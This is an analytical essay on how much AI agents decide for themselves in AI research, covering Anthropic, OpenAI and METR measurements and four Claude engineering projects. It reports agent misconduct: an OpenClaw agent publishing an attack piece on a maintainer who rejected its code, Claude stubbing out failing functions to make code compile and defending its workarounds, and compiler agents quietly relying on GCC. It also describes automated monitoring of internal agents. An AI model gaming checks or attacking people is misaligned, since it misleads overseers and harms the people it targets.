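Claude did more work for users who knew the subject well. The classifier also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules her reconciliation script has to enforce. A prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words.

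Long chains of unsupervised work are therefore associated both with Claude doing the planning and with users who can give precise directions. A log of 15 actions in a row doesn't show whether the agent was free to decide what to do or had excellent instructions.

The study's largest gap is that it covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. This includes agents that run on a schedule or in response to an event, which people are least likely to be steering. Claude probably makes a larger share of the decisions across all Claude Code use than in the sessions studied, but nobody has published that figure.

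### How often the work succeeds

An agent can also work alone and fail. Anthropic's June essay reports success rates for Claude Code sessions by the company's staff, grouped by difficulty. On the most open-ended problems, such as the crashing training jobs, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections, so the rate measures operating independence fairly directly, as long as success is judged correctly.

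The judge, however, is another copy of Claude. It sees only the record of the session, so faults that turn up later don't count. If it is as lenient as the early evaluators in the three-role harness, it will report too many successes. Anthropic has presumably used similar judges throughout, so the improvement in the success rate is better evidence than the rate itself. But changes in the work people bring could also explain the improvement, since Anthropic notes that they can move the rate in the short term.

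In the study of 400,000 sessions, the success rate depended heavily on the definition of success. For users the classifier rated as intermediate or better, 91–92% of sessions were at least partly successful. When success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user saying so, the rate was 28–33%. Many of the other sessions may have gone well without leaving such evidence. The users were ordinary customers doing all kinds of work, so their rates can't be compared directly with the 76% for Anthropic's engineers.

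Nearly all the evidence in these studies comes from Anthropic, which sells the product it is measuring, and most of it depends on Claude's interpretation of what Claude did. Anthropic checked some labels against records that don't rely on a model. For example, more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. Labels for who made a decision can't be checked this way because no such record exists.

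### Evidence from outside Anthropic

OpenAI has published comparable figures about its own researchers, most recently in *Research acceleration* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in March 2026, agents completed without human intervention 23% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

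These rates are much lower than METR's results would suggest. METR's curve has two parameters, so two points are just enough to fit it. If the tasks are taken to be about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale, the October rates imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The calculation is rough, and the 80% point lies far outside the data. But Naam also gets 16 minutes, using OpenAI's more detailed figures and adjusting them upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. From a similar chart by Google, he gets 9 minutes. He estimates that forecasts based on METR's benchmark overstate the 80% horizon inside these companies by a factor of 33 to 41.

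Part of the gap comes from differences in how fast the humans work. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, and Naam notes that an expert may work up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR hires. A task that takes one of the researchers an hour might take one of METR's hires all day, so METR would count it as a much longer task. Interventions also don't always mean the agent failed, since a researcher may step in to save time when the agent would have finished eventually. But the gap is more than a factor of 30, and the simplest explanation for the large remainder is that real work is messier than METR's tasks.

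OpenAI's averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded in 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing software for running finished models. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The percentages understate the agents' improvement if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned to pick tasks that agents are good at.

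The same article reports that the agents' working time per researcher has grown elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running 16 or more. Nobody can closely watch even four agents, so unsupervised work has increased in a way that the length of a single turn wouldn't show.

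The results of an outside test are consistent with OpenAI's success rates. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models that rank highest on its index of general ability.

The closest thing to an independent check on Anthropic is METR's 11-week investigation inside the company, published in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. But human researchers were still in control, and much of the speed-up came from using models as research assistants. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role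 soon". Outsiders can't fully assess that judgement because the public version of the report is heavily redacted. According to Naam, Anthropic insisted on the redactions.

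## How far agents choose what to work on

METR's investigators concluded that people were still in control of Anthropic's research, but they left open how much the agents decide. A researcher who asks an agent why a training run keeps crashing has chosen the question, even if the agent designs every experiment. If she asks it to suggest something worth investigating, she also hands over much of the choice of question. There is a fair amount of evidence about how agents perform on projects that someone else chose. There is much less about agents that choose the project, and most of it comes from settings where nobody depended on the result.

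### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's June essay on AI development includes a test of whether Claude can pick the next step in an investigation. The company reviewed Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

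The judge preferred the suggestions of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. The figure for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was 64%.

Anthropic acknowledges that the sample favours the models, because every researcher in it was about to make a poor choice. Opus 4.5 therefore matched people only at those moments. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This second sample favours the researchers, since most alternatives to a good move are worse.

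Together, the two figures allow a rough estimate of how often a model would beat a researcher over a whole session, though neither measures this directly. If a share p of the researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong, the judge would prefer the model in 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) of cases. That exceeds half only if p is above 0.68, so the researcher would have to go wrong in about two decisions out of three for the judge to prefer the model's choices overall. The estimate ignores decisions that are neither strong nor poor, and the 20% figure is for Anthropic's models in general, not Mythos Preview.

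The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments. There were only 129 moments, so each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A larger sample wouldn't fix the test's other weakness, which is that the judge knew the researcher's step had turned out to be a detour but could only guess where the model's step would have led.

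Even a perfect score would measure only the agent's method, because in each session the researcher had already decided that the crash or the poor benchmark result was worth explaining.

### Research with a score

The agents in Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak models supervising stronger ones had many more decisions to make, since people gave them only the problem and the scoring rubric. Their score was the share they recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor (the bottom) and the fully trained strong model (the top):

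(result − bottom) / (top − bottom)

If the bottom were 60% on some test and the top were 80%, the agents' 97% share of the gap would bring the strong model to 79.4%, and the two human researchers' 23% would bring it to 64.6%.

The agents put in 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing, whereas two people working an ordinary week put in about 80. The comparison is good evidence of what agents can do with a large budget, but it doesn't show that their ideas were better hour for hour.

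Because they had a score to raise, the agents also had less to judge for themselves. An agent in that position can try an idea, check the score and drop the idea if the score hasn't risen. It doesn't have to decide whether the idea is interesting or what would count as convincing evidence for it.

### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions without a score to aim for. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data going into a model for tables has changed in character.

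The papers' authors wrote out the questions without hinting at a promising approach. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model use, and credits for renting graphics processors. It could also search the open web. The authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Apart from setting up the project and supplying credentials, people stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. The agents did better than most of the researchers' collaborators had predicted. Nine of the eleven who answered the question had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the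 researchers gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject.

Both graders said the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, but the agents misjudged how hard to pursue an idea before dropping it. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on experiments too small to be conclusive, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

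Each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The reviewer also raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, including hand-picked test cases. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither rethought the research.

One agent arguably changed its goal. It was supposed to design a detector, but after several failed experiments it committed to writing a paper about a negative result. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap", because the agent had concluded from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful ones existed. A negative result can be a good answer to a research question, so the agent hadn't necessarily disobeyed anyone. But the authors had not specified what would count as an answer, and the agent decided this too early and on poor evidence.

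Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the harness is unlikely to explain them. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

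People chose the question in all these studies. The agents did very well when they could use a score to measure their progress, and badly when they had to judge it for themselves. This suggests they would probably struggle to choose research problems, which requires the same judgement with less evidence, because a scientist has to estimate what an answer would be worth before running any experiments.

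### The companies' own ratings

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* takes a broader approach and estimates how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. The company calls this estimate the R&D Automation Index. It borrows a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal for a standard list of the tasks that make up AI research, with a rating of how far AI has automated each one:

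| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as they did before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the parts together |
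| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the results |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

In August 2026, Anthropic put 26% of the work at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. It put more than 90% at level 3 or above, and none at level 5.

"Leads" is a slightly confusing name for level 4, because someone who leads a research project usually has a large say in its purpose, while an agent at level 4 starts from a request it receives. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an agent at level 5 would identify a problem itself, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Epoch's definition of level 5 doesn't include identifying the problem, so under that definition an agent could be fully autonomous on a task somebody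 else picked.

The 26% could still include some goal selection. The website Envisioning lists "Decide" as the first of the six categories in Epoch AI's proposal, and Epoch AI mentions tasks that call for taste, such as judging whether to scale up a particular training recipe. An agent that led such a task would help choose what the company does next, although a person would have to approve its choice. A single percentage can't show whether Claude's share includes many such decisions or is mostly debugging.

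IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, explains how Anthropic produced the 26% figure. The company extracted about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 542 entries. Claude examined how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Human experts made Epoch's ratings, which Epoch itself calls "quite subjective".

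The rise from under 1% to 26% may also overstate the underlying change. If Claude was already doing large chunks of many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time. This matters because people have started to extrapolate. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The projection rests on the assumption that the step from level 4 to level 5 is like the steps before it. But if level 5 requires agents to find their own problems, it requires an ability that the lower levels hardly tested.

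It's also unclear how closely people supervise work at level 4. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Engineers presumably watch their own agents as well, but they can follow only a small part of what 30,000 agents do, so some of the results they approve must depend on choices they never saw.

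OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. On September 6, 2026, the company announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also states that "people still set our research priorities". The name fits, since interns seldom choose their projects. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and whether that system chooses its own questions will matter more than how many days it can work.

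Both companies are reporting on themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures such as the index from inside the company, which would help with this problem.

### Does it matter who chooses the problem?

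Choosing which problems to work on is the part of research that humans still do, and Anthropic anticipates the objection that it is also the part that matters most. By that argument, an AI without that judgement would be a capable assistant but couldn't drive progress on its own.

Anthropic admits that today's training methods may never produce such judgement, but argues that progress might not need much of it. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, arrive years apart. Most advances in between come from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic says this work can be automated, and Claude is already good at it.

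The argument can be made more exact with Amdahl's law, which Anthropic mentions elsewhere in the essay. If people spend a share d of their time setting directions, and agents do everything else k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (d + (1 − d) / k)

Anthropic estimates that setting direction makes up a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that share is 5% and agents do the rest 10 times as fast, research goes about 6.9 times as fast, even if people still choose every problem. If the agents' part took no time, research would go 20 times as fast. To go faster than that, people would have to choose directions more quickly or let agents choose them.

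METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports on its eleven weeks inside the company, gives some outside support for the claim about speed. METR found that speed had doubled, but people seem to have kept choosing the problems. In the passages that thezvi reproduces, METR adds that it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Its estimate is also for "well-specified tasks", where agents do best.

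The argument is weaker where it assumes that the 1% and the 99% can be cleanly separated. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents the inspiration, a good question, and the agents still failed, because decisions about when an experiment is big enough or when to start again come up throughout the work. The essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* similarly argues that breaking a research project into tasks leaves a lot of "dark matter" that doesn't fit any category. If so, the share of research that needs human judgement could be well above single digits. Anthropic's argument depends heavily on how much of AI development involves open-ended questions and how much involves pushing up a known score, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know.

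As experiments become easier to run, the choice of problem may also become more important. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with highly capable models, now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. A laboratory that could run only ten experiments a month lost little by choosing them casually, but if it can run a thousand and has ten thousand candidates, it matters much more who chooses them.

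Anthropic suggests, more ambitiously, that research taste is just another skill that AI will lack for a while and then acquire, as it learned to explain jokes. This is possible, but research taste is hard to train because a choice of problem may take years to prove itself and may succeed or fail by luck, whereas people can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers might be able to train agents on their verdicts instead of waiting for results. The reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues rejected both bad papers, but they were given no good ones, so it is unknown whether they would have accepted one.

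Anthropic's best evidence that taste is improving is the next-step test, which concerns steps within a given investigation. The reply as a whole is quite persuasive about the speed of progress but provides little evidence about autonomy. If a company's researchers make discoveries twice as fast because they have excellent assistants, the researchers still decide what to look for.

### Agents without an assigned task

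The most direct way to test whether an agent can choose a goal is to give it none. Reinforcement learning researchers were doing this before language-model agents existed. In *CURIOUS* (2019), Colas, Fournier and colleagues built a simulated robot arm that chose which skill to practise, such as pushing a cube or stacking one on another. It favoured the skills at which its success rate was changing fastest, so it spent little time on what it had mastered or couldn't yet improve, and it went back to a skill it had begun to forget. But programmers had defined the available kinds of goal and written the rule for choosing among them, so the arm could not choose a kind of goal they hadn't included, such as clearing the table.

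Language models greatly widened the range of possible goals. Voyager, the Minecraft agent that ranks at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, used GPT-4 to propose each new task based on the agent's inventory, surroundings and record of past successes and failures. When Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), who built Voyager, replaced GPT-4's choices with a random sequence of tasks, the agent discovered 93% fewer kinds of item.

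The designers still did much to guide the agent's choice of tasks. Their prompt set the overall aim of discovery and asked for tasks that weren't too hard, and their code fixed the first task, which was to mine a log. Minecraft's structure also made the choice easier. Its tools and materials build on one another, so an agent with a wooden pickaxe has an obvious next goal, unlike a researcher starting from scratch.

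Stefan Szeider removed even the general aim. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), he ran six models from four companies, 18 runs in all, without giving them a task. An ordinary agent loop would have ended almost at once, since it stops when the model has nothing further to do. Szeider's harness kept the agent running, gave it a memory that lasted from one cycle to the next, and fed its own reflections back to it.

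The agents settled into three patterns. Some set themselves projects and worked on them over many cycles, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and others philosophised about their own nature. The pattern depended strongly on the model, and some models followed the same one in every run.

The agents selected goals in a plain sense, since no user had said which outcomes were acceptable and any agent that began a project had chosen it. But they acted only because of the harness, and the regularity within each model suggests that training had largely determined the choice. Anthropic saw something comparable when it let pairs of Claude Opus 4 models talk to each other with hardly any instructions. According to the model's 2025 system card, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence in 90–100% of the conversations. These experiments don't settle whether a preference that comes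 from training can be the model's own. They also don't show that the agents choose well, because nobody needed the projects or assessed them.

Even agents that run all day on people's own computers can depend on people to tell them what to look for. The best-known is OpenClaw, a free program that spread quickly in January 2026 and lets people give an agent instructions through ordinary messaging apps. Kirgis and colleagues used it as their harness and assigned a question and a deadline, but many owners leave it running with no particular job. The program then wakes the agent at regular intervals, by default every half hour, and tells it to read a checklist that the owner can edit. If nothing on the list needs attention, the agent reports this and goes quiet. If the agent rearranges a meeting, it has decided for itself that the change was needed, but only after a timer woke it and the checklist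 told it what to check. The owner may still feel that it acted on its own initiative.

An owner's influence on an agent can also be hard to see from outside. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in the same month, and visitors were startled to find agents apparently founding a religion and complaining about their owners. The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that nothing prevented a person from posting as an agent. Some of the posts may well have been an agent's idea, but readers can't tell which ones without seeing the owner's instructions.

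In one case from February 2026, the agent's instructions did become known. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun. The agent looked into his background and published an article attacking his motives, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Someone who later came forward anonymously as the operator said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. According to this person, a file describing the agent's personality included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. The person denied asking for the attack or reading it before the agent published it.

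If the operator's account is true, the agent chose its target and method, while a person supplied its purpose, its blog and much of its temperament. The account can't be checked, and an operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to say the same thing. Shambaugh could read everything the agent published, but not the file that gave it its job, which was on a stranger's computer.

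## Who decided what in four long engineering projects

Headlines about engineering projects often report what an agent built but not who wanted it built. Six questions help to fill that gap:

1. Who chose the objective?
2. Who defined success?
3. Who chose the method?
4. Who built the harness and supplied access?
5. Who could intervene, and how often did they?
6. Who judged the result?

The first question is about choosing goals, and so is the second if the agent can change which outcomes count. The others are about how the work gets done and how closely people supervise it. A single autonomy level would merge most of these answers.

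Four projects from 2026 show how the questions apply in practice. All used Anthropic's Claude, and the main account of each comes from someone at Anthropic.

### The projects and the people reporting them

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and mistakes in memory management kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May. This would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company that sells Claude,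 which he discloses at the start.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions a processor can run. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three families of processor. Carlini published this in February, when the model he used, Claude Opus 4.6, was new.

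In November, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic showed investors a video in which Tom Brown, a co-founder, talks about chips. He says that supporting a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but that Claude Mythos Preview "got Claude running on AMD in just three days, with basically no human intervention" (transcribed in Willison, 2026). Brown had told a similar story at AMD's conference in July, the same week AMD announced that Anthropic would use up to 2 gigawatts of its chips. AMD would also provide Anthropic with up to $5 billion under the deal, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026). Both companies benefit if people believe that AI makes it easy to switch to AMD.

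Anthropic's June essay describes the fourth project only briefly, in the shortest account of the four. It reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April, which made one class of API errors a thousand times rarer. (An API is an interface through which programs send each other requests.) The engineer overseeing Claude estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, or roughly one fix every working day.

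### Objectives and standards of success

Sumner considered several ways to make Bun more stable. He could keep fixing bugs one at a time, add safeguards to the Zig code, or move to C++ or Rust. He decided on a port to Rust before the work began, so the port, which was his means of reducing crashes, became Claude's objective.

He also decided that, to count as a success, the Rust version had to behave like the Zig version and pass the same tests. The existing tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked whatever language Bun itself was written in. On one version of Linux they make nearly 1.4 million checks. The Zig code also served as a detailed specification, since an agent could use it to look up what any part of the new program was supposed to do.

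Carlini asked for a compiler that used no outside code, could build the Linux kernel and was compatible with GCC, the established free compiler. He had given earlier Claude 4 models the same project as a benchmark. His harness restarted the agents forever, so they couldn't decide when they had finished, though one agent ended its own loop by accidentally killing the program that ran it. Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' environment, especially the tests, which came largely from existing compiler test suites. He explains that if the tests weren't nearly perfect, Claude would "solve the wrong problem".

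For the AMD port, Anthropic wanted to evaluate the chips before committing to them. In the *Advancing AI 2026* keynote (2026), Brown says that AMD supplied a rack of its MI355X chips, and that one engineer connected it to Claude, asked Claude to bring up the machine and left it running over the weekend. He doesn't say what test Claude had to pass. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that the job used "/goal", apparently the Claude Code command that keeps an agent working until it meets a condition. If so, somebody wrote a condition, which Anthropic hasn't published.

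Anthropic doesn't say who picked the class of API errors or decided how rare they should become. It gives the fixes as an example of "long-deferred cleanup", which suggests that people knew about the problem before Claude worked on it. It's still unclear whether someone assigned these errors to Claude or asked it to find something worth cleaning up.

### Methods and sub-goals

By Sumner's account, the port involved only two big decisions about method. He chose to translate the whole program at once instead of in stages, and to keep the structure of the Zig code so that his team would recognise the result. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and their findings became a second guide. An outside account, The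 Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, describes this preparation as the first step of the project.

Claude translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448. For each file in the trial, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Teams of agents later used much the same pattern to clear about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

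Within this plan, Claude made a huge number of smaller decisions, some of them bad. When Sumner asked it to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced functions containing errors with stubs, placeholders that do none of the real work. This satisfied the wording of the request but not its purpose. Claude also wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within a few hours Claude stopped both habits.

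Carlini's agents had more freedom to organise their work. They ran in a version of the Ralph loop, so each one began a session by reading the progress notes, then picked a task and saved a small file to show the others it was taken. No agent was in charge, and they usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, agents chose their own next task without asking anyone. These tasks were all sub-goals of building the compiler Carlini had asked for. He also specified some of the design and gave a few agents standing roles, such as removing duplicate code.

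One of the agents' solutions broke Carlini's requirements. To start up on the most common family of desktop processors, Linux needs a piece of code in an old 16-bit format of no more than 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for this piece. Carlini says Claude "simply cheats here", and he lists the problem among the compiler's limitations.

Brown says that Claude "ported or wrote almost 100% of the kernels" for the AMD chips. These kernels are small programs that do a model's heavy arithmetic. Anthropic doesn't say how many were adapted from existing code and how many were new. Shan and colleagues say that Claude was getting software Anthropic already used to run its models to work on the chips, and that AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source. Claude may therefore have had good examples to follow.

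In all four projects, agents could compare their work with something that already existed. Bun had its old version, the compiler had GCC, Anthropic's model already ran on other chips, and engineers could count the API's errors. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such reference, so the four successes are weak evidence of how Claude would handle a job with no known right answer.

### Access and interventions

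Carlini wrote the harness for the compiler project himself. It ran each agent in an isolated container with no internet access, and nobody had to approve the agents' commands or answer their questions. He describes them as working "without active human intervention", but he kept changing the conditions they worked under. When new features started to break old ones, for instance, he added stricter automatic checks.

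Carlini's biggest intervention came when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. All sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini wrote a new test that used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler to do the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files Claude's compiler had handled, and further rounds could narrow it down. Each agent could then work on a different bug. InfoQ's headline, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026), is fair, but its "almost" includes the test that got the project moving again.

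Sumner used a Claude Code feature that runs many agents according to a script, called a workflow. Claude wrote and edited the workflows at his request. About two minutes into the full translation, agents began using commands that set aside or erased each other's unsaved changes, so he had Claude ban those commands in the workflow. He monitored the work for most of the 11 days. When he found bad code, his policy was to fix the process that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. He doesn't say how often he stepped in, but he used about 50 workflows. If he launched them all himself, he started one about every five hours on average.

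Counts of approvals and interruptions would miss much of this. Sumner and Carlini redirected dozens of agents by editing a script or a test, without interrupting any of them mid-command. A claim of "no human intervention" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also covers changes people made to the tests, tools and instructions.

This matters most for the AMD port, where the only published description of how much people intervened is the phrase "basically no". Brown's story of an engineer who left Claude running over a weekend makes that plausible. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, says Anthropic also turned down an offer of help. But neither of them says whether the engineer had to correct the set-up first or restart a failed run. Anthropic's prospectus for investors is more cautious than the video. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*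 points out that the prospectus credits the company's engineering teams, "leveraging Claude", and gives no number of days.

An engineer oversaw the 800 API fixes, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the engineer read each one or only checked a graph of errors occasionally.

### Who judged the results

Sumner merged the new code into Bun's main project after every test had passed on six platforms. Before merging, he checked that the tests were really running and tried several commands himself. He had also read much of the Rust code alongside the Zig, though one person can't closely read a million new lines in 11 days. For the rest, he relied on the tests and on the reviewing agents, whose work he checked.

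Sumner lists 19 faults that the port introduced and the tests missed, all of which his team has since fixed. In one, Claude had left in a placeholder number, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed. The tests also measured whether the new Bun matched the old one, while Sumner's original aim was a more stable program. His better evidence of stability is that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, although some of those fixes came from work after the port.

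Outsiders can check parts of his account. Sumner says Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Willison looked inside his own copy and found the number of a Bun version that hadn't yet had a full release, which supports the claim.

Carlini published the compiler's code and history, so others can inspect it more closely. It passes 99% of most test suites, but he says it can't yet replace an ordinary compiler, and the code it produces runs more slowly than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's summary of the review in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner thinks that AI automates the implementation of software, which makes design and stewardship more important.

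Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have tested the AMD port or the API fixes. An error count is fairly objective, since anyone with the logs can see whether the errors stopped, but the four-year estimate is one engineer's guess about work that no person attempted.

### The answers side by side

The last two rows of this table don't answer any of the six questions, but they affect how much weight the answers deserve.

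| | Bun port | C compiler | AMD port | API fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the objective? | Sumner | Carlini | Anthropic, through an engineer's request | Not stated |
| Who defined success? | Sumner | Carlini | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who chose the method? | Sumner the strategy, Claude most details | Carlini part of the design, the agents most of the rest | Apparently Claude, for most of the low-level code | Not stated |
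| Who built the harness and supplied access? | Anthropic the product, Claude the workflows, Sumner the access | Carlini | An engineer gave access to AMD's rack; harness not fully described | Not stated |
| Who could intervene, and how often did they? | Sumner, who monitored on most days; no count | Carlini, who changed the tests and harness several times; no count | Presumably the engineer; "basically no" intervention | The overseeing engineer; no count |
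| Who judged the result? | Tests and reviewing agents, then Sumner | Tests, then Carlini and outside readers | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What existed already? | The Zig code and its tests | GCC and compiler test suites | Anthropic's software for running models, and AMD's open-source code | The API and its known errors |
| Who reports it, and with what interest? | Sumner, an Anthropic employee | Carlini, an Anthropic employee | Anthropic, while selling shares | Anthropic, in an essay on its own progress |

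No cell in the first row names Claude. Claude appears most often in the answers about method, and agents had the most freedom over method in the compiler project. The column for the API fixes is nearly empty, so we can learn the least about autonomy from that project, even though it has the most impressive estimate of time saved.

### Rewriting the AMD claim

Brown's sentence about AMD is broader than the footnote on the slide, which Tom's Hardware quotes. The footnote limits the three days to "prompt processing for one Anthropic model" on MI355X chips, at "a useful level of performance", while Brown's words "Claude" and "running" suggest that the whole family of models could answer users. A model processes a prompt before it starts to write a reply. Anthropic hasn't said whether the three days also covered writing replies, or how fast the model ran compared with Nvidia's chips.

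The comparison with earlier work is also uncertain. The footnote's figure of six to twelve months comes from Anthropic's past experience bringing up new chips. If that figure covers the whole job, the slide compares part of one job with all of another. Anthropic's chart shows both efforts reaching "~100%" with no indication of what the percentage measures.

A version that keeps to the evidence would read:

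According to Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to get one of the company's models working on AMD MI355X chips. In about three days, with little human help, Claude got the chips to process prompts at a speed Anthropic considers useful. It adapted or wrote almost all of the kernels.

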